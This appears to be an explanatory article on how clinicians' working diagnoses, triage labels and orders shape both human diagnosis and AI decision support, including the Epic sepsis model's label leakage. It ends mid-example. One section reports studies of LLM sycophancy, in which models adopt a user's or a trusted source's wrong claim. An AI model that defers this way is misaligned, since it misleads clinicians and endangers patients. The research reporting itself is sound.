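# Clinician framing and diagnostic momentum in AI clinical decision support

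## How a working diagnosis reaches a decision-support system

Clinical decision support is software that offers a clinician diagnoses, risk scores or next steps for a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed rules or compute a risk from recorded values. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers written questions. All of them depend on what people have entered. By the time a doctor consults the software, someone has usually settled on a working diagnosis, an unconfirmed diagnosis that a clinician is acting on. That diagnosis affects which tests the doctor orders, which symptoms reach the notes and how the doctor words a question to the software. The software may then repeat the doctor's suspicion in more confident terms. The suspicion may also improve the software's answer, because the doctor, unlike the software, has examined the patient.

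### The path of a label

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 71 and has been short of breath for two days. She has a history of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs, and she ran out of her water tablets last week. She also spent nine hours on a coach ten days ago, and her left calf has ached since. She now has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung.

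The triage nurse has a few minutes to decide how urgently the patient needs a doctor. He picks "shortness of breath" from a menu and types "history of heart failure, off tablets, query flare-up" beneath it. Neither of them mentions her calf. The menu choice is a code that any program can use directly. The typed line is free text, which older programs mostly skip or search for keywords, but an LLM can process all of it.

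The emergency physician reads that line before she meets the patient. She hears crackles in the lungs and sees swollen ankles, the left worse than the right. She orders a chest X-ray, an intravenous diuretic to clear fluid, and a blood test for natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The record stores each order, and the admission diagnosis, as a coded, timestamped item. The diagnosis menu offers "heart failure" but no way to mark it as probable. She types "known heart failure, ?fluid" as the reason for the X-ray.

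A risk model running in the background has no direct access to what the physician suspects, but her orders are a fair proxy, since hospitals seldom give intravenous diuretics unless someone suspects that the patient is carrying too much fluid. She did not order a D-dimer, a blood test that helps to exclude a clot, or a CT scan of the lung arteries, so the fields that would hold evidence of an embolism are empty. Even a model with no bias of its own towards heart failure would therefore have little information for detecting an embolism.

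The ward team receives a summary that reads "acute heart failure, day 1 of diuretics". By the second morning Mrs Hall has lost two litres of fluid and still needs oxygen. A junior doctor asks an LLM-based assistant what she should add for a 71-year-old with acute heart failure who remains short of oxygen after diuretics. She words the question as if the diagnosis were settled and asks only about treatment. If she had asked what could explain the low oxygen, she would have been requesting a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could account for the findings, usually ranked. If the assistant can also search the chart, it finds the heart failure label again in the nurse's line, the admission code and two sets of notes, one of them partly pasted from the other.

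### Five ways for the label to mislead

The frame of a case is what its description mentions, in what order, in whose words and under which suspected diagnosis. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. Only 22% chose the same programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die.

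Clinicians use the word "framing" more loosely. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, give the example of a patient handover, where how one team describes the case may determine how the next team judges it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives an example close to Mrs Hall's X-ray request, in which a radiologist who receives a scan request marked "probable Crohn's disease" may attribute a bowel mass to Crohn's, an inflammatory disease, and discount cancer. In the 1981 experiment, the two wordings carried identical facts, so any reversal of choice was an error. But the nurse's line does not mention the calf and adds an opinion, so a reader who responds to it may be responding to real information.

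Anchoring means giving early information more weight than it deserves and adjusting too little to what comes later. The idea goes back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (*Science*, 1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 in groups that saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry described the medical version and some thirty other failings in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (2002). He describes anchoring as fixating on the first features of a presentation, and grants that it often works. Mrs Hall's physician starts from heart failure and barely revises that diagnosis when she sees that one leg is more swollen than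 the other, although heart failure tends to swell both.

*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) separates the two biases by timing. Anchoring affects how much weight a clinician initially gives a piece of information, while confirmation bias affects which further evidence she seeks and how she reads it. The physician who asks Mrs Hall how many pillows she sleeps on (people with heart failure often cannot lie flat) but never asks about travel shows confirmation bias. The final diagnosis alone would not reveal which bias was at work, so Martínez and Martínez want experimenters to record the tests and questions that clinicians choose.

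Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before anyone has verified it. When Mrs Hall's natriuretic peptide comes back high, the physician takes that as settling the diagnosis and stops looking, although a large clot in the lung can also raise the hormone. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe this behaviour directly in 58 medical students. The students read 12 vignettes (written patient cases used for testing), some of which contained a misleading detail. When the detail came at the start, mean accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word compared with 0.49. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17 and reading speed did not reliably change. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that premature closure results from misplaced confidence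 in an early idea and is not a bias in its own right. However, the instructions told the students to work fast and that first impressions are often correct, which may have caused some of the haste.

All of this can happen in one person's thinking, but diagnostic momentum involves several people. It is the growing certainty of a diagnostic label as it passes between people and records without new evidence. Croskerry, who calls it "diagnosis momentum", describes an opinion that passes from a relative to a paramedic to a nurse to a physician, and seems nearly certain by the time the physician hears it. He writes that a label means that "someone else's thinking has been inherited". In Mrs Hall's record, the nurse's "query flare-up" became "heart failure" because a menu had no way to record the query, and the ward team then read it as a firm diagnosis. This could happen without anyone on the ward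 reasoning badly, as long as they assumed that whoever wrote the label had good grounds for it.

### What a model may do with a clinician's view

Suppose the junior doctor adds to her question that she thinks this is heart failure, and the assistant's answer shifts towards that diagnosis. The model may have treated her view as evidence, weighted by how often such views turn out to be right. It may have copied the words "heart failure" from the prompt, with no allowance for who wrote them or why. Or it may have agreed because she is the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view, correct or not, sycophancy. They commonly trace it to training on human ratings, which favour agreeable answers, so it need not imply a motive to please. Content steering is a broader term for a model's adoption of diagnoses or plans the clinician supplied, beyond what it would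 have produced alone, whatever the cause.

One answer to one doctor cannot show which of these occurred. Judging that requires knowing how much her opinion should have changed the answer.

### How much movement an opinion warrants

Bayes' rule supplies the standard. The prior probability of a condition is its probability before a new piece of information arrives. The likelihood ratio of that information is how often it turns up in patients who have the condition, divided by how often it turns up in patients who do not. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 75% is 3 to 1:

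posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*The N-terminal Pro-BNP investigation of dyspnea in the emergency department (PRIDE) study* (2005) enrolled 600 people who came to an emergency department short of breath, and 209 of them (35%) had acute heart failure. Using that share as the prior probability gives prior odds of 209 to 391, or about 0.53. Suppose, with invented figures, that physicians write "heart failure" for 60 of every 100 breathless patients who have it and for 15 of every 100 who do not. The likelihood ratio of the physician's opinion is then 60 ÷ 15 = 4. The posterior odds are 0.53 × 4, or about 2.1, which is a probability of 68%.

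A model given only the information that Mrs Hall was breathless and that her physician suspected heart failure should raise its estimated probability of heart failure from 35% to 68%. The result also depends on the prior. In *B-type natriuretic peptide and clinical judgment in emergency diagnosis of heart failure*, a study at seven centres, 47% of the breathless patients had heart failure. With that prior, the same opinion raises the probability to 78%.

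Now suppose the model moves from 35% to 90% after receiving the opinion. The odds rise from 0.53 to 9, so the model has treated the opinion as though its likelihood ratio were about 17. An update is an error when it exceeds what the added information warrants, and this ratio is four times what the opinion warrants. The update is an error even if the patient turns out to have heart failure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make the same point about language models in general. They argue that a model should be judged by the support available when it answers, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Mrs Hall has an embolism, but a model that moved to 68% for heart failure on the physician's word alone would still have behaved correctly. Estimating the likelihood ratio, however, requires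 outcomes from many patients.

In practice, the physician's conclusion may add much less information than it seems to. If the prompt already lists the crackles, the ankles and the missed tablets, and she reasoned from those alone, her conclusion adds no new facts about the patient, and an ideal reasoner would give it a likelihood ratio near 1. One reason to assign a higher ratio is that the physician may have noticed things she did not write down, such as how Mrs Hall looked or whether she could finish a sentence. Another is that the physician may be better than the model at interpreting the findings they share. How much weight either reason deserves varies by doctor and model and is seldom known.

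Repeating the label makes this worse. Suppose the nurse, the physician and the ward team all enter it in the chart, and a model treats each entry as an independent opinion with a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability of heart failure to 97%. If the physician and the ward team only copied the nurse's label, as happens in diagnostic momentum, the probability should have stayed at 68%. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1974 that redundant inputs make people more confident in a prediction while making it less accurate.

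The model's answer can become another copy of the working diagnosis. If the junior doctor tells an assistant "heart failure", gets the same diagnosis back and counts it as a second opinion, she becomes more confident without new evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly goes wrong if she treats a chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world when it generated them to fit her hypothesis. Automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, would add to the harm, but the mistake can happen without it.

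To tell weighing, copying and sycophancy apart, an evaluator has to run the same case twice, changing one element of the frame, and compare the answers. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use three versions: one with no opinion, one that attributes an opinion to an unnamed third party, and one that attributes the same opinion to the user. They count as sycophancy any extra movement that appears only when the opinion is the user's. They also ask the model for its prior and the likelihoods, compute the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and compare it with the posterior the model states. Their tasks were forecasting conversations and judging morals and manners. The third-party control is less reliable on a ward, because the user may be the only person who has examined the patient, and her view may deserve more weight than a stranger's. The check against Bayes' rule is also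 limited, because a model that rated physicians as infallible would pass it while adopting everything they wrote.

Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy towards the user explains less of why models accept wrong claims than is commonly thought. They took multiple-choice questions that four commercial models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied the claim's source. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an expert, a reference work or the output of a lookup tool far more often than either. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, not the user, made little difference. If this carries over to hospitals, an outdated diagnosis that an assistant retrieves from the chart could influence its answer more than anything the junior doctor types.

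A hospital that picked its assistant for resistance to doctors' opinions might get one that also gives too little weight to other evidence, such as the result when a ward nurse finally measures Mrs Hall's calf. In the same experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and its Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 looks much safer on that measure. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from either source, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

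## What a triage note does to human diagnosis

Many real patients have arrived at an emergency department in Mrs Hall's position, with known heart failure, new breathlessness and a triage note that a nurse wrote before any doctor saw them. Only some of those notes mention heart failure. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) used that difference to test whether the wording affects what physicians do next. They analysed 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 at 104 sites of the US Veterans Affairs health system. The patients' average age was 72, and nearly all were men. In 4.1% of the visits, the triage note mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (short of breath, congestive heart failure). The other notes gave only a complaint such as "SOB".

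Ly and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled visits to the same physician, so that differences in caution between doctors could not explain the result. They adjusted for age, heart rate, oxygen level, past clots, recent cancer or surgery, and the severity and duration of the heart failure. They excluded patients who had recently filled a blood thinner prescription, because those patients might already be in treatment for a clot and were otherwise unlikely to have one.

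After adjustment, physicians were about a third less likely to test labelled patients for pulmonary embolism than unlabelled ones (8.8% against 13.4%). Among patients who were tested, the test came an average of 90 minutes after arrival for labelled patients and 75 minutes for unlabelled ones. Physicians ordered natriuretic peptide, the blood test for heart failure, more often for labelled patients (78% against 71%). During the emergency visit, they diagnosed an embolism in 0.08% of labelled patients and 0.23% of unlabelled ones. Within 30 days, the rates were nearly equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Ly and colleagues infer that clots were equally common in both groups and that physicians found them later when the note mentioned heart failure.

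The evidence for delay rests on very few patients. Emergency physicians diagnosed two clots in the labelled group, but would have diagnosed about ten at the rate for unlabelled visits. Another 41 labelled patients were diagnosed later in the month. Late diagnosis was also common without the label. Emergency physicians diagnosed 231 clots in unlabelled patients, and 850 more were diagnosed after the visit, although some of those may have formed afterwards. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring probably accounts for only a small part of the delay in diagnosing embolism.

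Less testing also has benefits, because a CT scan can cause an allergic reaction or turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests. Across the labelled visits, the adjusted differences amount to about 200 fewer patients tested and six fewer clots found in the emergency department. Ly and colleagues could not tell whether the delays harmed anyone, so it is unclear whether the labelled patients were worse off overall.

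### Whether the nurse had seen something real

Patients whose triage note mentioned heart failure differed from the others in ways that could have influenced testing regardless of the note. In the previous year, 44% had spent time in hospital for heart failure, compared with 26% of the others. They were less likely to have a fast heart rate (14% against 21%), low oxygen (7% against 13%) or a recent cancer, any of which might make a physician suspect a clot. Adjusting for these and other differences only reduced the gap in testing from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, and a smaller analysis of matched patients gave similar results.

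The 30-day figures are harder to explain away. They allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for a mention of heart failure, which Bayes' rule uses to update the probability of a clot. The note mentioned heart failure in 3.8% of visits by patients who turned out to have a clot and in 4.1% of visits by patients who did not, a ratio of about 0.92. A physician who knew this would have lowered the estimated chance of a clot from 1.1% to about 1.0%, which hardly justifies cutting testing by a third. In an earlier study of Veterans Affairs records, Ly found that physicians tested more patients for embolism after seeing a case of it, which also suggests that testing depends on more than the patient's own risk.

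These results leave some room for doubt. The confidence interval runs from a fifth fewer clots among labelled patients than among the others to a third more. Small differences in risk can also justify large differences in testing if many patients are close to the point at which a test becomes worthwhile. And the count includes only diagnosed clots. If doctors kept testing labelled patients less after the emergency visit, some of their clots may never have been found, so the count may understate their risk relative to the others.

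The nurses may have been right about heart failure even though the ratio for clots was near 1. Ly and colleagues do not report how many labelled patients were having a flare-up, but if the note predicted flare-ups well, ordering more natriuretic peptide tests could have been sensible. The mistake, if there was one, was to treat evidence for heart failure as evidence against a clot, when a patient can have both.

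The records also lack some things that might have influenced physicians, such as coughing up blood, a swollen calf, or a nurse's memory of the patient's earlier flare-ups. Patients may have supplied the frame themselves. A man who tells the nurse that his heart failure is back will probably tell the doctor too, and the doctor may respond to him without reading the note. Ly and colleagues cannot rule this out, and can only reply that, if the note reflects what patients said, those who described their symptoms this way seem to have had as many clots as the rest.

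The critics Aberegg and Graham pointed out that earlier research on anchoring concerned numbers, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accepted this and agreed that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful.

### A suggested diagnosis by telephone and by letter

In a Swiss experiment reported in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 156 medical students assessed a mannequin that breathed, had a pulse and answered questions in the voice of a hidden physician. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. He said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and that the doctor had sent him in. A third of the students, chosen at random, heard that the doctor had called it an emergency, another third that he had called it a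 heart attack, and the rest that he had called it a pulmonary embolism. The script was otherwise the same, but the embolism group had five minutes instead of four.

Of the students who heard no diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack. Of those who heard "embolism", only 27% recognised it and 60% diagnosed an embolism. A correct suggestion raised accuracy only to 94%, but students did so well without one that the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit.

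Meyer and colleagues then tested 44 physicians, who were 95% accurate without a suggestion and 65% accurate with the wrong one. Those who heard "embolism" ordered a D-dimer more often and gave nitroglycerin, a drug for cardiac chest pain, less often. Still, 21 of the 23 physicians in that group either named the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that would probably have revealed it, so most of their errors might soon have been corrected. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because the difference in diagnoses was already clear, and early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect.

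In written cases, a wrong suggestion had much less effect. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave Dutch medical interns six referral letters. Two letters suggested no diagnosis, two suggested the correct one and two a wrong one. Among the 39 interns in the analysis, mean accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, and chance could explain the differences. Interns listed fewer possible diagnoses after either kind of suggestion (about 1.5, compared with 1.9 without one). A correct suggestion may have helped a good deal in one case, where six of the 12 interns who received it recognised a twisted ovary, compared with two of the 12 who received no suggestion. In another case, interns who received a correct suggestion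 did worse. The numbers for any single case are too small to rely on.

Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns withstood the wrong suggestions because beginners reason more deliberately. But the students in the Swiss experiment were also beginners, and they did worse than the physicians. The difference between the tasks seems a likelier explanation. The interns' referral letters already contained the findings, whereas the Swiss students had to ask for them. Those who reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong suggestion were more likely to have asked what the pain felt like and where it spread. If this is right, a label does much of its harm before anyone writes the case down, and a model that later works from the chart will lack any findings that nobody asked about.

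Ward teams do overturn emergency diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) followed 515 patients admitted from a Swiss hospital's emergency department to its medical wards. They found that 10.1% of the emergency diagnoses were wrong, late or missing something important when compared with the ward's final diagnosis. Discrepancies were less common when a specialist had helped in the emergency department. They were more common when the emergency physician had rated the case as difficult, so physicians had some sense of which diagnoses were unreliable.

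However, this method detects a wrong label only if the ward team corrected it. If Mrs Hall had left hospital with a final diagnosis of heart failure, her diagnosis would have counted as correct. *Framing diagnostic error* makes the more general point that when several clinicians agree on a diagnosis, an error can go unnoticed until someone complains or reviews the case.

### How often diagnosis goes wrong

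The best estimates for inpatients come from clinicians who reread the records. In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, Dalal, Plombon and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of general medical patients at a Boston teaching hospital suffered a harmful diagnostic error, and that 1.1% suffered severe harm. Pairs of trained reviewers read 675 of 9,147 cases. The researchers picked a larger share of the patients who had died or moved to intensive care, because they expected more errors in those groups, and weighted the results to represent all the cases.

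Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, used similar methods at five Swiss hospitals and found an error in 15% of 347 patients. About 12% suffered some harm, well above the Boston figure, but five patients (1.4%) suffered major harm, close to the Boston rate for severe harm.

The rate of diagnostic error in emergency care is more contested. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% result in serious harm from one. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) write in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* that the review extrapolated its overall figures from four small studies outside the United States. They instead started from 302,837 admissions of older Americans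 for ten dangerous conditions and looked for patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous nine days.

That had happened in 4.5% of cases. Subtracting the visits that similar people make anyway left 3.2%. This figure ranged from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess, and was 4.0% for pulmonary embolism. These are percentages of people who had the disease, not of all emergency visits, so they can't be compared directly with the 5.7%. They also exclude patients who, like Mrs Hall, are admitted to hospital with the wrong diagnosis.

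The usual estimate, based on three large observational studies, is that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 5% of US adults a year, or 12 million people. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites this figure alongside a UK estimate that avoidable significant harm of all kinds occurs in primary care at a rate of 35.6 per 100,000 patient-years. Diagnostic error accounts for around 60% of that harm.

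Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define an error. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, gives cancer as an example. Researchers who count a delay of a few weeks can find errors in more than half of patients, but fewer than 1% of those errors cause serious harm. Those who count only delays of more than six months may find errors in fewer than 10% of patients, but a quarter to a half of those errors cause serious harm. Death and permanent disability are less open to interpretation, which may be why the Boston and Swiss rates of severe harm agree much more closely than their overall rates. The Swiss reviewers also counted missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis.

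The number of errors found also depends on how hard researchers look. At two academic hospitals, one research group found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic errors when it followed patients prospectively, with telephone calls, as when it reviewed selected charts afterwards. Most estimates based on records are therefore probably too low.

The most cited national total comes from a calculation based on published rates rather than from chart review of this kind. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) multiplied the number of new cases of each dangerous disease by published rates of misdiagnosis and harm, then extrapolated to other diseases. They estimated 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Earlier estimates ranged from 40,000 to 4 million. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas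 and Graber (2023) call one of the oldest, 40,000 to 80,000 hospital deaths, a "back-of-the-napkin" figure. Newman-Toker has since defended the new total by noting that it is consistent with diagnostic error causing 5% to 20% of all US deaths. However, he led the original study, and that percentage is also an estimate.

### Bias, hindsight and missing knowledge

These totals don't show how many errors began with a misleading label, so reviewers usually go back to the records to find causes. Marx and colleagues first used a 13-item questionnaire to decide whether clinicians had missed an opportunity, then identified where the diagnosis had failed using a standard list. Clinicians had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all in 77% of the patients with an error. In 50%, they had given too much weight to another diagnosis, which is close to the definition of anchoring.

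Awanzo and Thompson describe a registry study of patients who needed intensive care within 48 hours of admission to a less intensive ward. The researchers identified confirmation bias in 56% of the cases from 2020. A widely cited study by Graber and colleagues found cognitive factors in 74% of diagnostic errors, according to *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*. Cognitive factors include faulty perception as well as bias.

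Critics object that reviewers who know how a case ended see bias where they would otherwise have seen ordinary judgement. A reviewer who read only the charts of the 41 labelled veterans whose clots were found late would probably find one physician after another who had settled on heart failure. But after more than 4,100 other labelled visits, nobody found a clot within a month. Many of the physicians at those visits must have reasoned the same way, and no one would have cause to review their charts.

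Reviewers can only partly guard against hindsight. Marx and colleagues read each record in the order events occurred, but still list hindsight as a limitation. Dalal and colleagues had reviewers look up to 90 days ahead in unclear cases to see whether a missed opportunity explained what happened next. Looking ahead helps reviewers find errors, but it also makes hindsight harder to avoid.

Reviewers can find it hard to agree even on whether an error occurred. The two Swiss reviewers independently identified an error in the same 18 patients, but they agreed on most of the other cases only after discussing their initial disagreement. Their judgements about what a doctor was thinking must be even less certain. Newman-Toker would avoid such judgements and call deaths preventable only when some change in care has reduced them.

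Reviews of records probably undercount errors, because so much goes unrecorded, and overstate the share that bias explains. The Veterans Affairs study and the mannequin experiment are less likely to overstate the role of bias, because both compared decisions made with and without a particular label, so nobody had to guess at a doctor's reasoning.

The medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argued in a 2017 review that doctors miss diagnoses more often from lack of knowledge than from bias. "Did not consider the correct diagnosis" is as consistent with ignorance as with bias. Ackfeld and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims that found flawed clinical decisions in 89% of cases and traced most of them to inadequate knowledge, skills or reasoning. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for bias, because claims reviewers also know the outcome. "Reasoning"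 could also include anchoring.

A study of medical students that Meyer and colleagues cite gives more direct support. The students misdiagnosed 43% of written cases, mainly because they lacked skill or knowledge or misjudged the context. Premature closure accounted for only about 10% of the errors. The variation in error rates between diseases also fits this view. By Newman-Toker's figures, emergency departments miss strokes about 14 times as often when the patient is dizzy as when the patient has weak limbs. They miss only 1% to 2% of heart attacks, after years of work on tests and protocols for chest pain. A general tendency to trust first impressions would not obviously produce such large differences.

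The best reply comes from the mannequin experiment, where random allocation gave the groups similar knowledge, yet one word from a family doctor cut accuracy from 92% to 27%. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who were misled had scored as well on a knowledge test as those who went on to reach the right one. Students who had listed spreading pain as a typical symptom of a heart attack were no more likely to ask the patient about it. But the test mainly asked them to list symptoms and read heart rhythms, which differs from knowing how to tell a heart attack from an embolism. The physicians presumably knew more about that, and the wrong label misled fewer of them, so knowledge may determine how far a label can mislead.

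The answer affects what a doctor needs from decision support. If she has never thought of a twisted ovary, software that adds it to her list may help even if she gives it a poor working diagnosis. Mrs Hall's physician already knows about pulmonary embolism and would gain more from a program that asked about the calf. A program that starts from "heart failure" is unlikely to ask about it.

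## Sepsis alerts that depend on what clinicians already suspect

A program's output can reflect a clinician's suspicion even when nobody types in a diagnosis, because the program uses orders like those for Mrs Hall. Researchers have studied this most closely in sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so many US hospitals run software intended to warn staff before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records.

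### From an order to a score

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's nursing director describes about 50 inputs, including vital signs, test results and medication orders.

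Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient with a fast pulse and suspects sepsis. She orders blood cultures to check for bacteria in the blood, a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, and an antibiotic. The record stores each order with a time, and the model uses the antibiotic order as an input when it next updates the patient's sepsis score. The order presumably raises the score, because patients with sepsis usually receive antibiotics. If the score crosses the hospital's threshold, the doctor gets a warning about a patient she is already treating.

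Clinicians' suspicion also entered the model through the outcome Epic trained it to predict. Epic identified patients with sepsis from billing codes. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will act, and its training data label patients with unrecognised sepsis as not having it. Removing antibiotic orders from the model's inputs would not correct this.

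Machine-learning researchers call it "label leakage" when inputs give away the answer in this way. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* compares it to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial, where someone learns which patients received the drug.

### Accuracy before the clinician acts

The usual measure of a risk score's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

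*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also rarely flagged patients whom staff had missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

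The Michigan validation counted scores up to the onset of sepsis, by which time doctors had often started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore stopped counting scores earlier. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took the highest score in each stay up to a chosen cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, if it came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The order came first in 85% of the stays with sepsis.

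| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the earliest cut-off, the share of flagged patients with sepsis was about the same as the share among all patients, so an alert barely changed the probability that a patient had sepsis. Counting only scores from before a blood culture order reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, but using the fluid order as the cut-off reduced it only to 0.61. Doctors often order cultures because they strongly suspect an infection. They ordered fluids in only 29% of the stays with sepsis, so that cut-off changed little for most patients.

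The model may also have done worse because it had less data. The record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The earlier cut-off therefore probably caused much of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues attribute the rest to Epic's use of inputs that reflect clinical intuition. Comparing the two falls gives only a rough estimate, because a model already close to 0.5 has little accuracy left to lose.

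The method may also have made the early scores look slightly worse than they were. Patients who never had sepsis and had none of the four orders placed presumably had their whole stay to reach a high score, while most patients with sepsis had only a few hours. This could help explain a result below 0.5.

In a different comparison, using data from 2019 and 2020, two simple scoring systems based on vital signs and organ function detected sepsis earlier than Epic's model and missed fewer cases. The researchers concluded that the model's warnings came long after clinicians had acted, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

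### What an order reveals about a patient

Orders raise a model's accuracy because clinicians usually have a reason for placing them. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how informative orders are in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each type of laboratory test, they predicted three-year survival separately from the result and from the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test). Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests.

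White blood cell counts can rise during an infection, but the time of the test is also related to survival. Of patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Few people have blood taken at 4 am unless a doctor is worried about them. Patients tested at night are also more often already in hospital, but Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained only part of the difference. They argue that researchers should treat such patterns as information about patients and not as noise.

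In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could predict outcomes from only demographic details, admission details and first-day hospital charges. They trained it on data from 42.9 million admissions. The charges showed, for instance, that a patient had a troponin test, which doctors order when they suspect a heart attack, but not what the test found. The model also had no vital signs or notes. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records. For readmission the figures were 0.71 and 0.77, and for a long stay 0.82 and 0.86.

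Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". Their result shows that a high AUROC is not evidence that a model provides information clinicians don't already have. It doesn't prove that the full-record model depended on orders, because two models can reach similar accuracy from different information. The comparison is also imperfect because the full-record model came from two hospitals and theirs came from 973.

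### Two patients with the same vital signs

Two hypothetical patients, Mr Ito and Mr Reed, both have sepsis, with the same fever, pulse and breathing rate. Mr Ito's doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures. Mr Reed had an operation two days ago, and his doctor attributes the fever to the operation and orders nothing.

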